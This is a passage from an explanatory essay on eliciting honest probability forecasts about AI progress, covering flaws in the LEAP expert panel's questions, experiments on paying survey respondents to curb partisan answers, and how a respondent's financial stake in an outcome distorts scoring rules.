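Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the figure was a predicted share of votes. A panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether she is 51% or 99% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard also pointed out that respondents had to choose the best match among three scenarios, so choosing the rapid one wouldn't mean everything in it had come true.

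The blogger titotal took up the argument about vote shares, and the institute corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards the mean, so her best answer is

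0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

If LEAP scored it by absolute error, her best answer would be her median, 20%. Neither rule would lead her to report her 23% belief.

The calculation also works in reverse. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answers 23%, she must think rapid progress has about a 4% chance. If she expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" when that is the right answer and 10% when it is wrong, the same answer means she thinks the chance is 26%. LEAP didn't ask people how reliable they thought the panel would be, so nobody can turn the published average back into a probability.

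Some respondents probably didn't make this calculation. The question took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted he had misread it. If some panellists reported a probability and others a share of votes, the average mixes the two.

Murphy and Karger, who also co-wrote the LEAP report, gave titotal several reasons for their approach. They wanted a question they could score, to learn how accurate experts are. They also trusted the whole panel more than any one member. Karger gave the example of a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say makes him set his own view aside, and lets the institute reward him for accuracy. Finally, they said the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, because those rested on several pieces of evidence.

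These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but they don't justify calling the answer a probability. A co-author of the report defended that practice in a reply to Bouchard, provided the institute made clear that respondents were choosing the best match. The reply cited work on reciprocal and proxy scoring, but those methods compare one person's probability with other people's probabilities for the same event. LEAP compares a predicted share of votes with the actual share, and the respondent never states a probability.

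titotal proposed replacing it with a series of questions:

1. What are the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress?
2. What are the chances that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice?
3. If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (The same question follows for the other scenarios.)

The second question is the best one to pay for. In the example above, "rapid" gets 90% of the vote if it happens, making it the most common choice. If it doesn't happen, it gets only 20%, which is too few to lead among three options. The expert's best answer is therefore 23%, the same as her belief. Her best answer would differ from her belief if she thought most of the panel might choose the wrong scenario, but the organiser could see this by comparing her first two answers.

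titotal thinks the third question can be scored too. But somebody would first have to decide whether progress had been rapid, and LEAP asked about the panel's votes precisely to avoid that decision. It is better to ask the first and third questions without a stake.

### The 2050 forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute used a majority vote for a later question. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen if it did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

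One of the article's headings gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI without mentioning that this date assumes the panel eventually agrees. A reader could easily conclude that the typical expert sees an even chance of AGI by 2050. But for someone who holds both median views, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%. The same calculation works for the other dates in the article.

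| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Her overall chance would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s.

The 40% isn't necessarily the panel's median either. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 80%, 100% and 30% that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, they put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the survey, but the experts' overall probabilities of agreement by 2050 are 40%, 20% and 27%, so the median is 27%. The institute should multiply each expert's two answers before taking a median.

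Unlike the answer to the question about rapid progress, the answer to this one is a probability. It is still a forecast of a vote, and the difference between that forecast and the expert's belief about AGI matters most for dates when AGI is unlikely. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 95% chance that a majority will recognise AGI if it exists, and a 10% chance that a majority will wrongly announce it if it doesn't. If she believes there is an 80% chance of AGI by some date, she should answer 78%. If she believes the chance is 5%, she should answer 14%, nearly three times her belief.

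The panel would also need to agree on what AGI means. The article's main text defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote instead refers to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. A system could satisfy the main definition years before it beat the best people in each field, or it could beat them but cost too much to satisfy the main definition.

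LEAP plans to run its surveys until 2028, so a vote in 2050 would need a panel that nobody has recruited yet. An expert who says 2050 has to predict that panel's opinions as well as the progress of AI. The institute could find out what she thinks about AI alone by asking her for the probability that a system meeting one fixed definition will exist by 2050, and paying her a flat fee for the answer.

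## Whether payment turns expressive answers into sincere ones

An expert who is promised a flat fee for her AGI forecast can name the year her employer likes to quote and still receive the full fee. The organiser can't tell from the answer whether she believes it.

American Democrats and Republicans disagree even about facts. In 2010, the pollster Harris Interactive found that 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said Barack Obama was born abroad. The two groups may have believed different things, or some Republicans may have answered expressively, to show what they thought of Obama. If some did, unpaid answers mix belief with attitude, and a small payment for accuracy might remove the attitude, because expressive answers would then cost respondents money.

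### The price of a loyal answer

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, use a simple model of how a respondent chooses between two answers, one of which makes her party look good. She likes to be honest, so the value of each answer to her starts at the probability she gives it of being true. An answer she gives a 30% chance is worth 0.3. If the organiser pays for correct answers, she adds the payment multiplied by the same probability. The answer that favours her party also gives her a fixed amount of pleasure, whether or not it is true.

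Let p be her probability that the loyal answer is correct, I the payment, and c the pleasure of giving the loyal answer. The loyal answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and the other answer is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She gives the loyal answer if c is greater than (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Suppose Fiona thinks the loyal answer has a 30% chance of being true and would get 0.5 units of pleasure from giving it. Greg thinks it has a 45% chance and would get 0.3 units. The payment for a correct answer is worth 1 unit to each of them. If the organiser pays for "don't know", that answer is worth 1.25 units, with 0.5 from admitting ignorance and 0.75 from the money.

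| | Loyal answer | Other answer | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona, unpaid | 0.80 | 0.70 | not offered |
| Fiona, paid | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Greg, unpaid | 0.75 | 0.55 | not offered |
| Greg, paid | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

Payment makes Fiona answer sincerely. Greg enjoys giving his party's answer less than she does, but he is so unsure of the facts that switching answers would hardly improve his chance of earning the money. He stays with his party's answer if he can only choose between the two, but gives it up when the organiser offers a guaranteed payment for "don't know". So a gap between the parties can survive payment even if nobody sincerely disagrees.

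A probability poll under the quadratic rule already offers Greg something similar, because a respondent with no idea can answer 50% instead of giving the partisan answer and receive the same amount whatever the outcome.

But a probability poll also lets people shade their answers instead of choosing a side. Suppose the driver believes there is an 80% chance that robot taxis will reach 1% of trips, but gets 2 cents' worth of pleasure from each point she takes off her forecast. With $10 at stake, each point down to 70% costs her less than 2 cents and each further point costs more, so she answers 70%. In general, she lowers her answer by v/(2S), where S is the stake and v is the pleasure of moving all the way from 100% to 0%, here $2. A $20 stake would halve the distortion to 5 points, while a $1 stake would leave her answering 0%. A larger payment reduces the distortion for this kind of respondent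 but doesn't eliminate it.

### Quizzes with a party answer

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment as part of a national internet survey in October 2008. Half of the participants, chosen at random, earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate with each correct answer. The researchers valued each correct answer at about 17 cents. Participants had 20 seconds for each question, so they couldn't easily look up answers. The questions covered subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush.

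Bullock and colleagues placed every answer on a scale from the most Republican to the most Democratic. Among the 419 participants who identified with a party, the average gap between the parties was 11.8% of the scale without the draw and 5.3% with it, a reduction of 55%. They calculated this from the eight questions on which the unpaid partisans clearly disagreed, which may exaggerate the effect a little because questions on which that group disagreed by chance were more likely to be included.

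The second experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2012. Participants answered with a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, and an answer was correct if the slider covered the true figure. One group got a flat 50 cents for seven questions. A second group got between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group got the same payment for correct answers, but could also answer "don't know" for a fifth to a third of that amount. Among 795 partisans, the average gap was 14.5% of the scale with the flat fee, 5.8% with payment for correct answers, and 2.8% when "don't know" was paid as well.

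The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because Bullock and colleagues put every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so those answers could not add to the gap. Participants chose "don't know" 48% of the time. If a random 48% of the answers in the second group had turned into "don't know", the gap would have fallen from 5.8% to 3.0% without anyone becoming more honest. The experiment shows that many people will admit to being unsure for a few cents, but not that the answers they would otherwise have given were insincere. Someone may sincerely think that unemployment probably rose and still prefer a certain 8 cents to a poor chance of 25 cents.

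In the published version, Bullock and colleagues (2015) conclude that the gulf in factual beliefs between the parties "may be more illusory than real".

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found an effect of similar size. They surveyed about 460 partisans in 2004 and 660 in 2008 on economic conditions such as unemployment and the federal debt, and paid some of them $1 or $2 for each correct answer. According to Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, unpaid respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to make an error that favoured their own party than one that favoured the other party. Payment halved the difference to 6 points. It clearly reduced the bias on the federal debt in 2004 and on the price of gas in 2008, but did not reduce it on questions about the estate tax.

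It is doubtful that respondents in these experiments were weighing pleasure against money. In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues appealed to a third group to be accurate but offered them no money. Overall, the appeal reduced bias about as much as the payment did. In the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues, 10 cents for a correct answer reduced the gap by 56% and $1 reduced it by 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If respondents were giving up the pleasure of a loyal answer for money, ten times the payment should have made them a good deal more honest. A simpler explanation is that respondents took the payment as a sign that the researchers wanted the truth and not their opinion of the president, which an organiser can tell them without paying.

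### Forecasts of inflation

Somebody could have known the answers to all those questions, but polls about AI ask for forecasts, whose answers nobody knows yet. The most relevant experiment for such polls is therefore one on inflation. For the preliminary paper *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on Prolific in September 2024, before the presidential election, and about 1,000 in March 2025, after Donald Trump had taken office. About half of the first group also took the second survey.

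Each participant forecast inflation over the next year, saw the Federal Reserve's projections, and then forecast inflation again. Everyone got $2 immediately and a second payment a year later. For a randomly chosen quarter of participants, the second payment was a fixed $4. The others could earn up to $10 depending on the accuracy of their first forecast, their second, or one of the two chosen at random. Rholes and Wabitsch set the amounts so that average earnings would be about the same with and without the accuracy payment.

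The results for the first forecast were as follows.

| | Median, no accuracy payment | Median, accuracy payment | Mean, no accuracy payment | Mean, accuracy payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, September 2024 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Republicans, September 2024 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Democrats, March 2025 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Republicans, March 2025 | 1.8% | 2.0% | −1.6% | −0.6% |

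Without an accuracy payment, each party expected higher inflation when the other party held the White House. Rholes and Wabitsch report that payment reduced the gap between the parties by roughly 70%. The gap is the average distance between Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts at the same position when each party's forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest, so it reflects all the forecasts and not just the averages. With a flat fee, the gap was 8.6 percentage points before the election and 18.2 after it. An accuracy payment for the first forecast cut it to 2.2 before the election (by 75%) and 6.1 after it (by 66%).

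Distances that large come mostly from people who gave extreme numbers, and the typical partisan moved much less. In March 2025, the gap between the two medians fell from 3.2 points to 2.0, a reduction of 38%. An organiser who reports medians, as LEAP usually does, should therefore expect a smaller benefit from payment than the headline figure.

Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement was cheap talk, meaning answers that people didn't believe but gave because there was no penalty for being wrong. Their best evidence is that payment moderated Republicans' forecasts far more than Democrats' before the election, and Democrats' far more than Republicans' afterwards. A lasting difference between the parties, such as one in education, could not explain this reversal.

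Some of Rholes and Wabitsch's other results suggest that payment did more than discourage expressive answers. Before the election, it also cut the average forecast of Independents from 8.4% to 3.4%. They had no party to cheer for, though many may have disliked the government. People who could earn money on their first forecast were 13 percentage points less likely to give a whole number, which Rholes and Wabitsch treat as a sign of greater effort or certainty. Paid forecasts were also closer to those of professional economists, which anyone can find online. Payment may have led some respondents to stop expressing a political view and others to do some arithmetic or a quick search.

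The experiment is also relevant to panels that survey the same people repeatedly. Rholes and Wabitsch compared people's last forecast before the election with their first one after it. Their estimates imply that Democrats changed their forecasts by an average of 10.2 points with a flat fee but only 3.0 points when both surveys paid for accuracy. For everyone else, the figures were 4.8 and 3.3. If the same thing happens with forecasts about AI, a flat-fee panel could show a large change in expectations after an election or a scandal when only people's feelings about the government or the AI companies had changed.

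### Bets on Donald Trump's return

Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, also used payments for forecasts, but found few insincere answers. In late November 2020, they asked 932 Republicans who would be president on 21 January. They then offered each person a ticket for a $100 draw, valid only if the candidate they picked was president that day. The share who picked Trump fell from 26.6% to 20.9%, so about a fifth of those who first predicted he would stay in office seem not to have meant it.

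The following July, rumours circulated that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August. This time Graham and Yair randomly assigned people to a plain question or to a choice of tickets for a $500 draw. Among about 2,000 Republicans, 14.9% of those asked the plain question predicted his return, compared with 14.5% of those offered the tickets.

If each draw had a single winner, a correct ticket was worth about 10 cents. Payments that small shrank the gap by more than half in the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues, so the format may explain more of the difference than the size of the payment does. A ticket reveals only which outcome a person thinks is more likely. A Republican who said that Trump was certain to return, but privately put the chance at 60%, would have chosen the same ticket as one who really was certain. A question about inflation accepts any number, so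 it leaves far more room to exaggerate. A probability poll is in between, since respondents can exaggerate, but only as far as 0% or 100%.

Graham and Yair also tried methods without money on the claim that Joe Biden won in 2020 only because of fraud. Asking people to set their feelings aside and say what they believed made no clear difference. In another test, respondents said how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their opinion of any one statement. The researchers estimated from these counts that 52.7% of Republicans agreed with the fraud claim, compared with 55.0% who said so when asked directly. Appeals for honesty don't always work as well as they did for Prior and colleagues, because some people already mean what they say.

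Graham and Yair report that Adam Berinsky used appeals and lists of this kind in 2018 and also found little expressive responding. They add that in March 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues offered people money for accurate forecasts of COVID-19 cases, and the partisan gap in forecasts did not change. Malka and Adelman reviewed the research in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) and called the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political questions "limited and ambiguous".

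The sincerity of partisan answers varies by topic, and the evidence doesn't support treating them as mostly insincere or as all sincere. Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which topics will attract insincere answers, so an organiser can't simply apply a correction from the inflation study to a poll about AI.

### Uncovering a belief or changing it

Even where payment narrows the gap, it may not have uncovered what people already believed. Bullock and Lenz distinguish cheerleading, in which a respondent gives an answer she thinks is false, from congenial inference, in which she has no answer ready and works one out in a way that suits her side. She may remember mainly the facts that favour it, or follow a rule such as "if the other party was in charge, things got worse".

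The driver dislikes robot taxis. If someone asks her for a forecast without payment, she may first think of a taxi that blocked an ambulance and a city that banned the taxis. She answers 20% and means it. With $10 at stake, she also thinks of the three cities where the taxis arrived last year, and answers 60%. Payment has improved her forecast, but she didn't think the probability was 60% before the organiser offered her money.

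This reading fits much of the evidence as well as cheerleading does. It would explain why an unpaid appeal can work, since people can take more care without a bonus. It also fits the reversal in the inflation forecasts, because after Trump took office Democrats had a new reason to dwell on bad economic news and Republicans no longer had one.

Bullock and Lenz point out that people can give partisan answers even when they are trying to be accurate. Someone asked about inflation under Ronald Reagan may remember only that he was a Republican, and reasonably guess from her general opinion of Republicans. Paying her more won't change that guess unless she knows something else.

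An organiser who wants to know what the public believes needs to find out whether payment stops people lying or gets them to think more fairly. A respondent might say 20% when unpaid and 60% when paid. If she was cheerleading, knowingly giving a false answer to support her side, 60% is her real opinion. If she was making a congenial inference, reasoning towards the answer that suited her side, 20% is probably closer to what she would tell her friends or take into account when she votes.

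An experiment could test whether payment makes respondents drop a lie or reconsider the evidence by varying when they hear about the money. Suppose an organiser compares people who want AI development to speed up with people who want it to stop, and randomly assigns respondents to three groups. The first group gets a flat fee, and the second hears about an accuracy payment before seeing the question. The third reads the question and has a minute to think, but hears about the accuracy payment only when the answer box appears. It then has ten seconds to respond, which is enough time to drop a lie but hardly enough to reconsider the evidence.

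Suppose the gap between the two sides is 30 points with the flat fee and 12 points when respondents know about the payment from the start. If announcing the payment late also reduces the gap to 12 points, respondents already had the more moderate answers in mind. If the gap stays at 30 points, payment works by changing how people think. A gap of 21 points would suggest that each explanation accounts for half of the effect. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood used a late announcement in research published in 2018. The method works only for the first question, because respondents expect the payment after that.

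Another approach is to watch what respondents do before they answer. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid people for correct answers on subjects such as climate change and gun sales, and let them choose which sources to consult. Payment reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about a third but didn't change which sources people chose. That counts against one form of congenial inference, though paid respondents could still have read the same sources more fairly.

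### Whether people act on their answers

In the 2008 experiment, Bullock and colleagues found that unpaid participants' answers about the facts predicted how they planned to vote, which suggests that the answers weren't just noise. Among these participants, answers that were one standard deviation more Democratic were associated with a 22-point higher chance of supporting Obama. Among those with a chance of the gift certificate, the difference was 13 points.

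Bullock and colleagues take this as a warning that ordinary surveys exaggerate how much people's view of the facts affects their vote. The unpaid answers partly measured how people felt about the parties, and those feelings predict votes. Malka and Adelman argue instead that people use such claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change, and that these loyalties guide what people do. Someone who drops one claim when paid keeps the loyalty and can find another claim to support it.

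Both interpretations are plausible, and which one matters depends on what the organiser wants to predict. An organiser predicting whether robot taxis will reach 1% of trips should prefer the answer the driver gives with money at stake, but her unpaid 20% may be more useful for predicting whether voters would support a ban, because it includes her dislike of the taxis.

There is also evidence that people act on unpaid forecasts. In a test published in 2015, Olivier Armantier, who also worked on the Burkina Faso experiment, and several colleagues asked consumers what inflation they expected, then had them make investment choices whose payoff depended on future inflation. The choices were correlated with the stated expectations, and most people made choices consistent with them. Those who didn't tended to have less education and to be worse with numbers. So unpaid forecasts can reflect real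 beliefs, at least on a subject that affects people's shopping and savings. This may be less true of forecasts about when AI will solve a famous mathematical problem, because fewer people have had to make a decision that depends on the answer.

### Loyalty, advocacy and reputation in forecasts of AI

Many AI forecasters have a side, though they don't divide neatly into two parties. An employee may repeat her company's optimism, a campaigner may want to warn the public, and a professor may want to stay consistent with what he said on television last year.

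Company loyalty should be the easiest of these to spot. According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the top AI laboratories predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of LEAP's experts expect slower progress. If industry employees were repeating their bosses' forecasts, they should stand out from the other experts. But the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant.

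This is mildly reassuring, but it isn't evidence that LEAP's prizes made anyone honest. Every panellist can win a prize for accuracy, so there is no unpaid group to compare them with. The experts might have given the same answers for a flat fee.

The similarity between the groups doesn't prove that the answers are sincere either. A person's field is a poor guide to which side she is on. Most of LEAP's industry respondents don't work for the leading AI companies, and a policy group can include people who exaggerate in opposite directions. The groups are also small. With 80 people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 30 points in their forecasts, a survey will usually fail to detect a difference of less than about 9 points.

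The gap between experts and the public is wider. For 2030, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath and to assist with 18% of American work hours, while the median member of the public expected 50% and 10%. On average, experts gave a 32% chance that AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22%. Some members of the public may have answered low because they dislike AI. But they may also know less about it, or have a better sense of how slowly their own workplaces change, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

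An expert who wants to influence policy has little to gain from a false answer. If one of 339 experts reports 90% instead of the 20% she believes, the panel's average rises by about 0.2 percentage points, and the median may not move at all. She could have more influence by writing a newspaper article. If she answers 90% because she enjoys it, her motive is expressive, and a payment or a reminder to be accurate might persuade her to report what she believes.

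Payment is less effective against concern for reputation. With $10 at stake, a 20-point misreport costs the professor 40 cents on average, a trivial loss if it lets him avoid contradicting himself in public. The organiser can address this concern better by promising not to publish individual answers. Publishing them could also encourage honesty, since few professors want colleagues to see that they were badly wrong. But this works only if the question settles while people still remember who said what, so anonymity is better for a forecast about 2050.

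To find out how much forecasts of AI express attitudes, an organiser should first ask respondents whether they want AI development to speed up or slow down. A few weeks later, the organiser would ask them to forecast something that will be settled within a year, and randomly assign them a flat fee, a flat fee with an appeal to be accurate, or a payment for accuracy. The organiser would then check whether the appeal or the accuracy payment brings the two sides' forecasts closer together than the flat fee does. If forecasts again have a standard deviation of 30 points, the organiser needs about 280 people on each side in each group, or about 1,700 in all, to have a good chance of detecting that a 20-point gap has halved. LEAP's expert panel is far too small for this, and its public panel of about 1,400 could fill only two of the three groups. With just two, the organiser should start by comparing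 the flat fee with the accuracy payment, because if payment makes no difference, there is little reason to spend money on testing the appeal.

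## When money is worth more in one outcome than another

Even if an accuracy payment stops respondents from answering out of loyalty, it can give them a new reason to misreport, because the money may be worth more to them in one outcome than in the other. The driver, who stood to lose fares to robot taxis, had this reason to report 75% when she believed 70%. In forecasts of AI, this effect can move answers by much more than five points in either direction.

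### The weighting formula

Let w₁ be what an extra dollar is worth to a respondent if the event happens, and w₀ what it is worth if it doesn't. As before, p is the probability she believes, r is the probability she reports and S is the most the organiser will pay. Under the quadratic rule, the value she can expect from her payment is

S[p·w₁(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)·w₀(1 − r²)].

As r rises, this value changes at a rate of 2S[p·w₁(1 − r) − (1 − p)·w₀·r]. The rate is zero at her best report, which is

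r = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

If a dollar is worth the same to her in both outcomes, w₁ and w₀ cancel and she reports p. Otherwise she does best by overstating the chance of the outcome in which she values money more. The stake S doesn't appear in the formula, so cutting it doesn't bring her best report closer to her belief.

Suppose Hana thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will reach some milestone by a given date. She expects the milestone to make her so rich that a dollar will be worth only a fifth as much to her. Her best report is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%. With $10 at stake, reporting 17% instead of 50% pays her $4.44 less if the milestone arrives and $2.22 more if it doesn't. But if the milestone arrives, the missing $4.44 will be worth only as much to her as 89 cents would be otherwise.

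Ian thinks the chance is 17% and values money equally in both outcomes, so he also reports 17%. The organiser gets the same answer from two people who disagree a great deal about AI.

| Value of a dollar if the milestone arrives, compared with if it doesn't | Best report for a belief of 50% | Best report for a belief of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| One fifth | 17% | 2% |
| Half | 33% | 5% |
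| The same | 50% | 10% |
| Twice | 67% | 18% |
| Five times | 83% | 36% |

### Why another payment rule doesn't help

Suppose an organiser offers x dollars if the milestone arrives and y dollars if it doesn't. The offer is worth 0.1x + 0.5y to Hana and x/6 + 5y/6 to Ian. Ian's value is always one and two-thirds times Hana's, so they rank all such offers in the same order. Every payment rule is a set of offers to choose from, so no rule can get Hana and Ian to give different answers. Under the binarized rule they both report 17%, and on the price list they both switch to option B at row 17.

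*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the general version of this argument and a more extreme example. A woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would enjoy money far more if she could spend it with him. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, her best report under the quadratic rule is 90%. An employer who wants to extend the husband's contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80% would wrongly extend it after relying on her answer.

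Some theorists have replied that this doesn't matter, because her 90% correctly predicts which bets she will take. That answer works for someone who wants to predict her bets, but not for an employer or organiser who wants her forecast. Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along.

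In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler worked out when money from other sources distorts reports. They considered scoring rules, lotteries like those in the price list, and promissory notes, which ask the expert to put a price on a ticket that pays if the event happens. If each extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert, all three methods reward honesty. If the value of a dollar depends on how much she already has, the lotteries still reward honesty as long as she has no other stake in the event, but the other two methods also need payments close to zero. If she does have another stake in the event, all three methods can lead her to misreport.

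So a small stake can solve the problem of risk aversion but not this one. Kadane and Winkler (1987) made this point in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* against the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who argued that small payments made the curvature of the utility function unimportant in practice. They added the condition that the expert's fortune, apart from the payments for her answers, must be independent of the event.

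*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) cites Karni and Safra's *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* and work by Kadane and Winkler for the result that a scoring rule can't identify a belief without further assumptions about the respondent's utility. With the binarized rule, the organiser has to assume that money is worth the same to the respondent in both outcomes. The quadratic rule requires both that assumption and the assumption that the respondent is neutral towards risk. An organiser who knew an expert's finances could try to correct for them, but the wife's bank statements wouldn't show how much more she would enjoy money if her husband recovered.

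### Remedies for a short poll

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem, but most are impractical for a poll. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) and one of the two methods in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment Is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) assume that there is a limit to how much good or harm money can do. As the payments grow without limit, the reports approach the respondent's beliefs. No organiser can afford such payments, and hypothetical ones give respondents no financial reason to be honest. Jaffray and Karni's other method first uses a respondent's choices to work out what she stands to gain or lose outside the poll, then asks for her beliefs. This takes many extra questions and, as Tsakas points out, works only if her interest in the event is financial.

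Tsakas's own solution in 2022 was to ask about something else that the respondent has no reason to care about once she knows the outcome. For example, the organiser could tell Hana that a forecast predicts the milestone will arrive, and that a coin toss decided whether it came from an expert or from someone guessing at random. The organiser then asks two questions:

1. If the milestone arrives, how likely is it that the guesser made the forecast?
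2. If the milestone doesn't arrive, how likely is it that the guesser made the forecast?

Hana is paid for her first answer only if the milestone arrives, and for her second only if it doesn't. A dollar is worth the same to her whoever made the forecast, so she does best by answering both questions honestly. Suppose an expert's forecast would raise her belief in the milestone from 50% to 75%. She should then say the chance that the guesser made the forecast is 40% if the milestone arrives and 67% if it doesn't. The guesser had a 50% chance overall of making the forecast, so the organiser can work out that she puts the milestone at 62.5% given the forecast. Her belief without the forecast is then 0.40 × 62.5% / 0.5 = 50%.

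This is clever, but few members of the public could come up with 40% and 67%. Small mistakes also change the result a lot. If Hana answered 45% instead of 40% to the first question, the organiser would conclude that she believes 69%.

Tsakas's 2021 method needs only one extra question, but it shows only whether a report is too high or too low. The organiser must be able to make the event slightly more likely, for example by donating to a candidate before an election. After reporting her probability under the binarized rule, the respondent chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her a prize and the candidate a donation, and tails gives neither anything. In the second, heads gives her the prize and tails gives the candidate the donation. If money is worth more to her when the candidate wins, she prefers to get the prize along with the donation, so she chooses the first toss.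 This choice shows that her reported probability was too high.

The same question would rarely work for an AI milestone. If a donation to an AI company raised the chance of the milestone by one in a million and the prize were $10, Hana's choice between the coin tosses would make a difference to her of less than a thousandth of a cent. Respondents who dislike the company would also choose based on that dislike, which Tsakas warns would spoil the test.

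A short poll can ask each respondent whether the event would make her richer or poorer, and by roughly how much. The organiser could then reverse the formula, but the accuracy of the correction depends on a guess about how much a dollar is worth to her in each outcome. If a dollar is worth a fifth as much to Hana when the milestone arrives, a report of 17% implies a belief of 50%. If it is worth half as much, the same report implies 29%. It is safer to leave the individual answers unadjusted and publish separate results for people with and without a large financial interest in the outcome.

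### Abundance and company shares

Economists often assume that doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar to her. On that assumption, if a dollar would be worth one fifth as much to Hana once the milestone arrives, she expects to be spending five times as much. That would be an extraordinary expectation if the milestone were a benchmark score, but not if it were machines that can do every job. A paid poll could therefore understate how likely optimists think an economic transformation is, because they expect to need the money least if it happens.

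Employees with shares in AI companies have the same reason to report low. Suppose an engineer has $1 million in savings and shares that will be worth $3 million if a milestone arrives and $1 million if it doesn't. Her wealth would be $4 million if the milestone arrives and $2 million if it doesn't, so a dollar is worth half as much to her in the first case. If she believes the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving, her best report is 43%. Loyalty to her company may lead her to report a higher number.

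The shares would affect her differently if her forecast could change what happens. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. If the forecaster predicts rain, the mayor may move a ceremony indoors and hire the hall. The paper develops scoring rules that offset such an interest, but the organiser needs some idea of how much the expert stands to gain. One person's forecast can hardly change what happens through the median of a large panel, but it might in a poll of five advisers to a minister.

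Money could also be worth more if AI transforms the economy. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which AI takes over labour, and households that are wealthier when it is invented control more of the automated labour. Savings held just before the invention are therefore especially valuable. If a respondent expects a milestone to come shortly before such an invention, and a dollar to be worth twice as much as a result, she should report 67% when she believes 50%. But if the milestone is the invention itself, a payment made afterwards comes too late to increase her share of the automated labour. An organiser who doesn't know which future respondents expect can't tell whether the payment pushes their answers up or down.

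### Catastrophe and bets on extinction

If a respondent can't collect when the event happens, w₁ is zero and her best report is 0%, whatever she believes. Paying for accuracy on a question about human extinction would therefore reward everyone for denying the risk. A milder form of this problem affects ordinary milestones. Suppose a respondent thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving and that, if it does, there is a 20% chance a disaster will prevent her from collecting. If money is otherwise worth the same to her in both outcomes, her best report is 44%.

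Two people who disagree about extinction can still both expect to gain from a bet if the pessimist gets her money first. Suppose a sceptic gives her $100 today and she promises to repay $300 in 15 years if humanity survives. The sceptic could have turned $100 into $208 by investing it at 5% a year, so he expects to gain if he is nearly certain that humanity will survive. The pessimist thinks there is a 50% chance that it won't, so she expects to repay $150 for money that would be worth $208 by then.

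But a bank loan is also a bet of this kind, since nobody repays a bank after extinction. If the pessimist can borrow $100 at 5%, she will owe only $208 if humanity survives, so she should borrow from the bank instead of the sceptic, however worried she is. She may also refuse the sceptic's offer because she has nothing she wants to buy with an extra $100, or because she prefers to plan for the future in which she survives and has to repay the debt. Her refusal is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't believe what she says. The sceptic has a good reason to refuse too, since someone who expects the world to end may not save enough to repay him.

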